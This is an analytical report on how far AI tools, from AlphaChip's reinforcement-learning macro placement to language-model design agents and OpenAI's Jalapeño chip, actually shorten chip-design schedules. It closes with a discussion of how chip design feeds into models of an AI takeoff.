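The best-documented optimiser is Google's AlphaChip, which places macros, large ready-made circuits such as memories. One block of an AI chip can contain a few hundred macros among millions of standard cells. The macros' positions largely determine how long the wires are and where they get crowded.

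The researchers who built AlphaChip hoped to shorten chip projects. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) notes that chips take years to design, so engineers have to guess what AI models will need in two to five years. A much shorter design cycle would let the hardware keep up with the models.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to get a higher score, called the reward. It treats placement as a kind of board game:

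1. The software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, typically with about 30 rows and 30 columns.
2. It takes the largest macro that it hasn't placed yet and rules out any position that would cause an overlap or too much crowding.
3. A neural network chooses one of the remaining positions. This choice is the action.
4. After placing the last macro, the software positions the clusters of standard cells with a method that treats the wires as springs.
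5. It calculates the reward and adjusts the network to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

The reward in the 2020 experiments was:

**reward = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion)**

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest tenth of the grid. Both terms are quick estimates, because a commercial layout tool can take many hours to evaluate one placement properly and the network needs hundreds of thousands of examples. The reward also comes only after the last macro is placed, so the software needs many attempts to learn which earlier moves helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this inefficient learning as a weakness of AlphaChip.

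Mirhoseini and colleagues trained the network on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and tested it on five new ones. To measure the final result, they fixed the macros in place, had a commercial tool position the standard cells, and compared wire length, timing, area and power. AlphaChip took no more than six hours per block, and they judged its layouts at least as good as those of a team that had worked on the blocks for several weeks. In the final version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2021, they made the same claim for "all key metrics".

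This claim is about the time needed for only one task, at equal or better power, performance and area (PPA). It also compares hours of computing with calendar weeks, part of which the engineers probably spent waiting for their own tools.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, rejected the claim in *The False Dawn* (2023). The paper argued that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, the decades-old method of random moves that TimberWolf used. Markov published a later version in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. When Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmarks, the company didn't provide any.

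Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They pointed out that Markov had no new data and had relied on two earlier evaluations, one of which he had co-written without saying so. He also worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* investigated his concerns, found them without merit and published an addendum to the paper in 2024.

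The other evaluation was by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their collaborators. Goldie and colleagues objected that it had skipped the preliminary training on other blocks, used too little computing, stopped training too early and tested only older process nodes. The team then repeated its experiments with Google's own pre-trained network, about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, twice the suggested amount of training and some 7 nm designs. The results are in the latest version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The table shows the results for a four-core processor with 220 macros, using a 7 nm research library:

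| Method | Wire length | Time to place macros | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 8.9 m | 58 hours | 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 10 hours | 780 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 m | 39 minutes | 5 |
| Human expert | 6.5 m | Under 12 hours | |

The last column counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, as Cheng and colleagues do for another design. Their machines took about 2.6 times as long as Google's to train the network, so AlphaChip might have taken 22 hours on Google's equipment, which is still much longer than 39 minutes.

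AlphaChip did better in some of the other tests, beating simulated annealing on one timing measure in six of nine cases, although annealing gave shorter wires in seven. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six tests on large designs.

Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's reward poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout. They ranked 30 good placements by the reward and then by the final results. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for timing. The software could therefore greatly improve its reward without making the chip any faster.

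This is the strongest independent evidence, because the test designs and scripts are public. It doesn't show how well AlphaChip works inside Google, where the network places blocks similar to those it trained on. Google reports that in a blind 2020 comparison, AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Nobody outside Google can check this, because the blocks are secret. Kahng also has a stake in the dispute, since he led the development of RePlAce, a method Google claimed to have beaten.

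The dispute also affects estimates of how much time AlphaChip saves. Google compared it with several weeks of work by a production team, but the experts in the later study needed less than 12 hours per design, and the commercial placer needed less than two. A company that already has a good placer would save little time by switching to AlphaChip, even if AlphaChip's layouts were slightly better.

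### What Google has reported since

Google kept using AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, engineers used its layouts for 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 blocks of the v5p and 25 blocks of Trillium, the sixth generation. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the wires in its layouts were 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts on the v5e and 6.2% shorter on Trillium.

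Google DeepMind states in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that AlphaChip has accelerated the design cycle, but the results it presents are block counts and wire lengths, not project durations. The tape-out dates don't suggest a speed-up either. The v5e layouts taped out in August 2020, the v5p layouts 13 months later in September 2021, and the Trillium layouts another 13 months later in October 2022. Tape-outs did not become more frequent as AlphaChip's role grew, but the projects may have overlapped, so the dates don't show how long each one took.

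The shorter wires improve PPA, but probably only slightly. On the four-core processor, AlphaChip's layout had 36% more wire than the human expert's but used only 2% more power. If wire length has a similarly small effect on a TPU's power, a 6.2% reduction in wire length would save well under 1% of the power. That saving could still be worthwhile on a chip that Google makes in large numbers.

Goldie and colleagues also report that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip's layouts were scoring better than human experts' layouts. The team's job was to deliver a working chip, so it had good reason to avoid unnecessary risks.

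### Tools that search over settings

Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus search for the best way to run existing design software. A layout tool has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells and how much to favor speed over low power. An engineer usually tries a few combinations, reads the reports and adjusts the script. A search tool starts many runs with different settings, abandons the poor ones, and uses the results of the others to decide what to try next.

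The user decides when to stop. Suppose an engineer working by hand needs eight weeks to get a block's power consumption down to 100 mW. With invented numbers, a search tool might do this:

| Length of search | Power | Reduction per extra week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 mW | |
| 2 weeks | 95 mW | 5% |
| 4 weeks | 92 mW | 1.6% |
| 8 weeks | 90 mW | 0.5% |

A team can stop the search after one week and get the same block seven weeks earlier, or let it run for eight weeks and finish at the usual time with a block that uses 10% less power. The vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as "up to eight times faster" and as saving "up to 10% of power", but no customer would get both on the same block.

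The best choice depends on how much delay matters. If customers value a 1% cut in power as much as delivery one week earlier, the team should stop after four weeks, having cut power by 8% and saved four weeks. If the launch date is fixed and the block would be ready in time anyway, the team should use all eight weeks.

AlphaChip offers a similar choice between speed and quality, but on a shorter timescale. Its pre-trained network can place the macros of a new block in less than a second, and several hours of further training on that block improve the placement. A few hours of computing are usually worth it for a block that will be part of a chip for years.

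Independent measurements of commercial tools are rare, partly because their licences usually forbid customers to publish comparisons. Goldie and colleagues gave this restriction as their reason for not naming the two placers in Google's blind test. Most published figures for DSO.ai and Cerebrus therefore come from the vendors or from customers the vendors chose to quote. Such figures can show that a tool worked well on some project, but not what a typical customer should expect.

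### How language-model agents design circuits

Language models can help with more of the design process, because specifications, RTL code, test programs and tool scripts are all text. An agent is a language model that can also run software and act on the results. For the averaging filter described earlier, which takes the mean of the latest four 8-bit numbers, an agent might work like this:

1. It reads the specification and plans the circuit and its tests.
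2. It writes the RTL and a testbench.
3. It compiles the code. If it forgot to declare a signal, the compiler reports an error and the agent corrects it within seconds.
4. It simulates the circuit. With four inputs of 255, the output should be 255, but the simulator reports 63.
5. It traces the output back to the register that holds the sum. The register has 8 bits but needs 10, so the agent widens it and repeats all the tests.
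6. It writes scripts for synthesis and layout, runs the tools and reads their reports. If a signal arrives too late, it changes the settings or the RTL.
7. It runs the final checks and gives the results to an engineer.

Zang and colleagues describe the early steps as two loops, a fast one for errors the compiler can find and a slower one for mistakes in what the circuit does. The slower loop depends on finding the cause of a failure. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026), a review of 46 systems, reports that one agent's pass rate rose by more than 25 percentage points when it could trace a failing signal through the code's structure instead of searching the text.

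The loop can't correct a misunderstanding that affects both the circuit and its tests. This is why design teams normally have different people write the two. In *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), chip engineers at Meta and several academics report many cases in which AI had written both.

### Results on realistic designs

Agents do very well on small exercises and much worse on work that resembles a commercial project. According to Youngman and colleagues, the best systems solve more than 95% of the problems in two popular collections of small circuits. On tasks such as writing testbenches or completing a design in several steps, the success rate ranges from about 3% to 34%.

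AI-written designs can pass their tests and still be wrong or larger than necessary. In one study, a formal equivalence check found that 44% of the AI-written designs that passed their tests were not equivalent to the correct design. The study also reported complete failure on designs of more than about 3,500 lines. In another study, working AI-written circuits took up 11–38% more area than versions optimised by people.

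These results come from different papers and models, and some of the models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Lee and colleagues report that newer models are getting better at writing RTL, as measured on a harder benchmark. The agent that took a processor core from a 219-word specification to a finished layout in 12 hours also did far more than write one small module. But as of December 2025, Zang and colleagues knew of no language-model agent that had taken an industrial chip to tape-out without human help.

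Some systems coordinate several agents across the design process, so that a problem found in the layout can lead to a change in the RTL. Youngman and colleagues report that one such approach improved timing by 15–30% and area by 10–20%. They estimate that a coordinated system costs about six times as much to run as simpler ones on a small design.

The main design software companies have begun to sell agents and assistants. Wang cites Cadence's February 2026 announcement of the ChipStack AI Super Agent, for design and verification, and a Siemens announcement of agents for its Questa One verification software. Synopsys sells an assistant that answers questions about its manuals, another that writes short scripts, and an editor that finds mistakes as engineers type. These descriptions come from the companies that sell the products and don't show how much time customers save.

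*Revolution or Hype?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written for a conference panel, presents experts' differing views on how far such tools would go. Xi Wang of Southeast University thought that language models could eventually automate the whole design process. Leon Stok of IBM found them useful for summarising long timing reports and writing tests, but too imprecise for the final checks on a chip with billions of transistors. Markov expected traditional algorithms to remain better at layout and formal verification. An agent can avoid some of these limitations by calling the traditional tools, as in the loop above, but then it has to wait for them to run.

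### Sorting the reported gains

The table sorts the main results by what stayed the same and what improved:

| Evidence | What stayed the same | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2020 experiments with AlphaChip | PPA, or it improved | Time for one task, from weeks to hours |
| Google's figures for Trillium | Not stated | Wire length, by 6.2% |
| Cadence's placer compared with AlphaChip, in the tests by Cheng and colleagues | The circuit and the later layout steps | Wire length, by 31%, and computing, by more than 99% |
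| Coordinated agents, reported by Youngman and colleagues | What the circuit does | Timing, by 15–30%, and area, by 10–20% |

Only Google's early experiments measured time at equal or better PPA, and the later tests cast doubt on that comparison. None of these results shows how many engineers or months a project needed. The next section covers the most prominent claim about a whole project, which concerns OpenAI's Jalapeño chip.

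The tools may still shorten schedules, despite the lack of evidence. Researchers can compare two layouts of the same circuit in a few days, but a fair comparison of project lengths would need two teams to design the same chip, one with the tools and one without. No company would pay for that, so published results will tend to report gains in power, performance and area (PPA) even if the tools also save time.

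### Why a faster task may not shorten the project

Suppose a chip takes 100 weeks to design and one task takes 30 of them. If a new tool makes this task ten times as fast, it takes 3 weeks and the project takes 73:

**share of time saved = 0.30 × (1 − 1/10) = 27%**

Even if the task took no time at all, the project would be only 30% shorter.

This assumes the task is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when the project can finish. Suppose engineers spend the same 30 weeks on layout while another group spends 25 weeks on verification. If layout now takes 3 weeks, the team still has to wait for verification, so the project is only 5 weeks shorter. If verification takes 30 weeks or more, the faster layout saves no time.

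Lee and colleagues make a similar calculation with data on 5,928 software developers at Microsoft, who spent about 44% of their time on work that AI could speed up, such as coding and testing. If AI did that work ten times as fast, the developers' overall productivity would rise by a factor of:

**1 ÷ (0.56 + 0.44 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.66**

They spent the rest of their time on things like meetings, email and specifications. Lee and colleagues know of no equivalent data for chip engineers but expect the pattern to be similar. AI can help with some of those activities too, so 1.66 isn't a firm limit.

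Verification is the task most likely to delay a project. An agent that writes RTL in an hour instead of a week doesn't reduce the number of situations that engineers have to test. It may give them more to check, because the team has time to try more versions. Agents can also write tests and look for the causes of failures, which would save time on verification itself. But Rolf Drechsler of the University of Bremen warned on the same panel that even an error rate of 0.1% could be catastrophic in a chip, so he wanted formal tools to check whatever the models produce.

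**Long tool runs** limit how quickly an agent can learn from its mistakes, because even an agent that reads results in seconds has to wait for an eight-hour run to finish. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that repeated routing, simulation and verification delay large designs by weeks.

An agent can, however, start the next run immediately. Lee and colleagues describe engineers who run the tools overnight and look at the results the next morning. At one eight-hour run a day, 30 attempts take 30 days. An agent working around the clock could do three a day and finish in 10. This may be one of the better ways for agents to shorten a project, because it removes waiting between steps that must happen in order. If the agent's mistakes caused a third of its runs to fail, getting 30 useful results would take 15 days.

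**Software licences** limit how many runs can happen at once. A company can start a hundred copies of an agent, but each layout run needs a licence, which vendors typically charge for by the year. With 10 licences and eight-hour runs, the company can complete:

**10 × 24 ÷ 8 = 30 runs a day**

A hundred agents sharing these licences would each get a result about every three days. Ten agents would keep the licences just as busy, so the other 90 add nothing at this stage. The company can buy more licences, so the limit is its budget more than the technology.

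Approximations can help with both problems. Lee and colleagues suggest using free open-source tools and fast predictive models for early attempts, and keeping the licensed tools for the final checks. Youngman and colleagues cite models that predict power with an error below 2% and run more than six times as fast as the usual tools. Such models could rule out most poor designs before anyone starts an eight-hour run.

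Even when a faster task is on the critical path, the team may use the time saved to repeat the task. In the 100-week project, engineers could run the three-week task ten times and keep the best result. The chip would have better power, performance and area (PPA), but the project would still take 100 weeks.

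## What does OpenAI's nine-month chip show?

The strongest recent evidence that AI can shorten a whole chip project comes from Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. When the companies unveiled it on 24 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because OpenAI's own models had sped up some of the work. OpenAI believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance custom chip. A custom chip designed from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, according to Shilov (2026) in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

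Nine months would be half the usual time or less. But OpenAI and Broadcom had been working on the chip for some time before the nine months began, and AI was only one of several likely reasons for the speed.

### When the nine months began

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The count therefore leaves out the specification and early architecture work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the tape-out to November 2025, so the team must have begun the RTL in about February 2025.

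| Date | Event | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2024 | OpenAI and Broadcom start working together | −19 |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing | −16 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About −12 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| Early 2026 to May 2026 | First samples | +2 to +6 |
| 24 June 2026 | Public unveiling | +7 |
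| 25 August 2026 | First detailed results | +9 |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | +13 |

Some of these dates are approximate. The first comes from the podcast announcing the partnership (OpenAI, 2025), in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the companies had been designing the chip for about 18 months. A year earlier, IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024) had described the discussions as at an early stage, with about 20 people on OpenAI's design team. The date of the first samples is also unclear. In OpenAI's timeline, its coding agent, Codex, was running on the chip in early 2026, but Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had worked with real chips for only three months.

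News reports from February 2025 are harder to reconcile with the nine-month figure. *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* (Tong, Cherney and Hu, 2025) reported that OpenAI would finalise its design within a few months, and TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025) reported that tape-out was expected in the first half of the year. So people close to the project expected the design to be nearly finished around when the nine months began. They may have been too optimistic about Jalapeño, in which case its tape-out came at least four months late. Or they may have been describing an earlier design that OpenAI replaced, in which case the team had already practised on another chip.

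The size of the time saving depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting point | Months to tape-out | Saving compared with 18 months | Saving compared with 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL | 9 | 50% | 63% |
| Architecture concept | About 12 | 33% | 50% |
| Hiring and first design work | 16 | 11% | 33% |

A project that starts from scratch presumably includes the architecture work, so Shilov's range is probably best compared with the 12- or 16-month figure. Either figure would still be fast for a new team's first chip.

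### From tape-out to deployment

Jalapeño's wait for deployment has lasted longer than its RTL and layout work. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that only a limited number of systems would be ready in 2026. Shan and colleagues expected production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report that deployment had begun.

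If it begins on time, the project will have taken about 30 months from mid-2024. If the RTL and layout had taken 18 months instead of nine, and everything else had taken the same time, the total would have been 39 months. The faster design cycle would have shortened the whole project by 23%.

Nvidia's Rubin, a competing AI chip, taped out one month before Jalapeño, but systems with Rubin were already starting to reach customers in August. Nvidia has launched many chips and has established suppliers and software. Finished chips may also have to wait for a data centre. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company could ship significantly more AI chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

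OpenAI also kept changing the chip after its first tape-out. By August a revised version, B0, was in the factory. Shan and colleagues report that it delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, A0. If B0 is the version that goes into mass production, the team needed up to 18 months from the first RTL to finish the design on which OpenAI will sell computing time. The A0 samples ran language models at the intended speed and power, so B0 may be meant more to improve the chip than to fix it.

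### What AI did

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives AI a larger role than the June announcement did. In June, OpenAI attributed the project's speed to the joint development of hardware and software, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models. In August, it wrote that AI had enabled the team to reach tape-out in nine months. OpenAI said AI had explored different implementations and shortened the cycle of changing, measuring and verifying the design. It said AI had also improved the arithmetic circuits, so the team could "fit more compute performance into the chip on schedule".

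Shorter loops can save time, while better arithmetic circuits improve PPA. The words "on schedule" suggest that the team used the improved circuits to get a better chip by the planned date rather than to finish early.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described this choice in the October 2025 podcast. He said that the models had helped bring the schedule forward and had also produced "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. As a deadline with Broadcom approached, the team chose to keep looking for more improvements until time ran out rather than stop to study the models' changes. He added that human experts could have found all of these improvements, but would have needed another month to reach some that were far down their lists.

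The published savings are more modest than "massive". AI shrank the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model, by 10% and the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8%. Shan and colleagues say the timing and power of these blocks also improved, although OpenAI did not give the exact test conditions. ServeTheHome reports a 56% gain over a human design for one type of multiplier but doesn't specify whether the gain was in area, power or speed.

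With matrix units 10% smaller, the same area holds about 11% more of them:

**1 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11**

The effect on the whole chip is smaller. OpenAI has not published how much of the main piece of silicon the matrix units cover, but if they covered 30%, the saving would free 3% of that silicon's area.

That area is valuable because Jalapeño's main piece of silicon is already about as large as a factory can print in one exposure, roughly 800 square millimetres, so the team could not use higher productivity to make it bigger. In the earlier model of size and time, such a cap is one of the conditions under which better tools shorten a project. This may help explain why OpenAI used some of the gain to finish sooner, although it could also have put several large pieces of silicon in one package.

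The team also used its faster loops to keep changing the design for longer. OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that they made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. Being able to make such late changes is useful, but a team that wanted only to finish early would have frozen the design sooner.

Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, was more cautious about AI in the same podcast. He said it was already saving his software engineers a lot of work, but on the hardware side, "we're not there yet". He was speaking about a month before tape-out. Broadcom was responsible for turning OpenAI's design into a physical chip, so AI may have helped much more with OpenAI's part of the work than with the layout.

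The clearest time saving may have come after tape-out, in software. With Codex and a newer model, OpenAI's engineers got three language models outside the original production plan running at high performance within two months. AI-written code for selected parts of one of them ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' version. Meta took eight months to get a ranking model into production on MTIA 2i, whereas OpenAI's models ran in a laboratory test, so the two times are not directly comparable. Still, AI seems to be good at this software work.

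### How good the chip is

A team can finish sooner by designing a worse chip, so the significance of the nine-month schedule depends partly on how well Jalapeño performs. In August OpenAI compared it with two Nvidia systems, the GB200 and GB300, on three openly available language models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated chip power. It also completed responses in 28–57% of the time the Nvidia systems took.

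Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They considered Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison than its older chips because Rubin uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with Rubin results published in July, Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt and about the same output per dollar. The tests used short, single requests, which are easier to optimise for than long sessions with an AI agent.

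So OpenAI does not seem to have finished quickly by accepting a poor chip. AI probably contributed only a small part of the chip's quality, since much of it comes from the architecture and the memory. Jalapeño keeps data close to the circuits that use it, so moving data takes less time and power.

### Other reasons for the speed

Broadcom has designed custom chips for other companies for years. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. All About Industries' *OpenAI and Broadcom Unveil First Jointly Developed AI Chip* lists Broadcom's experience, reusable blocks and manufacturing ties as likely causes of the short schedule, and Shilov also points to reuse. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "blank-slate design", which describes the architecture, so the chip could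 still include reused circuits.

OpenAI's engineers were experienced too. Richard Ho, who leads the team, and several colleagues had worked on Google's TPUs. They also chose a highly repetitive design. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of memory. If the core slices are copies of one design, reusing it would have saved a lot of work.

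The chip's purpose also made the work easier. Jalapeño runs finished language models and doesn't have to train them, and it has no older software to support. Because OpenAI also writes the models and the software, its engineers could move some difficult tasks from hardware to software, such as deciding where data goes and when the cores communicate. Shan and colleagues dispute that the chip suits only OpenAI's models, because it ran several others well. Even so, running language models is a narrower job than that of a general-purpose graphics processor.

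Money probably helped too. Industry sources told Tong and colleagues that one version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million, or twice that with software and supporting equipment. Shan and colleagues see the timeline as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but in the same passage they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Any of these could explain the short schedule, so the schedule alone can't prove that AI sped up the design.

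Nobody has published the schedule of a similar Broadcom chip designed without OpenAI's models for comparison. Meta and Microsoft spent longer on their own AI chips with less success, but they had different teams, partners and goals.

### How to separate AI's share

It would be most useful for OpenAI and Broadcom to disclose the schedule they agreed on before the models began to contribute. Brockman said AI had brought the schedule forward, so the companies presumably know the original date. If they planned 12 months and took nine, AI could have saved up to three months. If they planned nine from the start, whatever made that plan realistic deserves most of the credit.

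They could also publish how long each task took, with and without AI, and which tasks were on the critical path. Broadcom's records from other 3 nm projects would give a baseline for the layout and show how much circuitry it reused.

OpenAI's team had 40 people in February 2025. At that size, nine months of work comes to 30 designer-years. That total leaves out everyone at Broadcom, so it sounds tiny for such a large chip. Outsiders can't calculate the project's design productivity without knowing how much work Broadcom did.

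OpenAI's next two chips will provide more evidence. In August it described the second generation as "deep in development" and the third as "taking shape". The models used in designing Jalapeño date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available. If AI was a major reason Jalapeño took only nine months, later projects of similar size should be noticeably faster.

A faster second project would not settle the matter, because the team can reuse parts of the first chip. Suppose the second chip is the same size and reuses 60% of Jalapeño's logic. On the old roadmap assumption that reused logic takes half as much effort as new logic, the work would fall to:

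**0.40 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.70**

If the schedule fell in proportion, the same team would need 6.3 months instead of nine without any improvement in its AI tools.

OpenAI may also use the productivity gain for something other than a shorter schedule. It says it is aiming for better performance per watt in the second generation and fast responses at a reasonable cost in the third. Kawwas said the companies were already working on packages with several large pieces of silicon, which would remove Jalapeño's size limit. A second chip with twice the silicon and another nine-month design cycle would follow the industry's usual pattern. The third generation's schedule will be easier to interpret if OpenAI publishes comparable dates, because it can be compared with the second's, and both chips will have had an earlier one to build on.

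## How much does an AI takeoff depend on faster chip design?

Even if AI halves the length of chip projects, AI itself may not improve much sooner, because developers also improve it through better software and by buying more chips. A takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, could come from faster chip design, better software or more chips.

### Three feedback loops

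*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, which produce better AI researchers. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest layers of a chip. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

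| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

The authors call these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The odds also don't depend on how long a chip project takes, because a loop accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields enough improvement. Delays determine how long each round of the loop lasts. In the past, each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, even though chip schedules hardly changed.

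Chip design is not directly part of the software loop, which can run on existing chips. It matters to the loop only if a shortage of computing power holds back research.

In the chip technology loop, design contributes directly and is one of the quicker parts. ASML's improvements reach customers only after someone has built new machines and installed them in factories, whereas a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, according to Davidson and colleagues. The first finished chips still take seven to nine months from tape-out, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Judging by Nvidia's sales, the authors estimate that the industry needs about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. If it spends those 12 months making a chip that is twice as fast, total computing power rises by only half compared with making the old one:

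**(1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5**

Design matters less in the chip production loop. A better design gets more computing power out of each wafer, but the number of wafers depends on factories that take years to build.

### When the software loop accelerates

According to Davidson, whether progress accelerates depends on how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This number is usually called r in growth models. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers get better at finding them, and progress slows.

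The reasoning takes two steps. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of software requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

**2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took three months:

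| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | More than 4,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 8 months |

The range runs from near-stagnation to an explosion, so the estimate of 1.2 only weakly supports either outcome. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is more optimistic that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. If they are right, chip design could be too slow to matter. OpenAI's Jalapeño will have taken about 30 months from the first design work to deployment, if deployment starts on time. At an r of 1.2, software would improve 1,000-fold before a chip whose design began at the same time entered service.

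### Do experiments need more chips?

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would mostly queue for their turn. How much they would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra labour can replace missing computing power. The following table uses a standard formula from economics, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing:

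| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour and the same computing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35 times |
| 1 | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| 0 | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With one model, they found that labour replaces computing easily. With the other, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models, they found that the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle which result is right, and none of the companies had anything like a hundredfold increase in labour while its computing stayed fixed.

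Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and r measures the return on labour and computing together. If the amount of experimental work a chip can do never improves, r has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. If every doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments a chip can run, the threshold falls back to 1. (The estimate of 1.2 counts only the return on researchers' thinking, so its threshold is 1 in either case.) The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a very large model.

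They sometimes can't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example, with invented numbers, of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. Past estimates of r include the benefit of such growth, but computing power would stay almost constant during a rapid software takeoff. Davidson thinks the correction is small. In his illustration, a company measures a gain of about 3.3-fold over a year, which falls to 2.5-fold if it tests the new algorithms at the previous year's scale. That is still enough to reduce r by about a quarter:

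**ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 0.76**

If the same correction applied to the estimate of 1.2, r would fall to about 0.9, so even a modest error in that estimate could mean that r is below the threshold of 1.

### How fast software improved in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses this data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

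A pseudonymous commenter offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so its spring 2026 model may have combined two years of ordinary research with computing power that was already available. If so, the average over the whole period, roughly 0.045 a year, is a better guide to the underlying pace. That is about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

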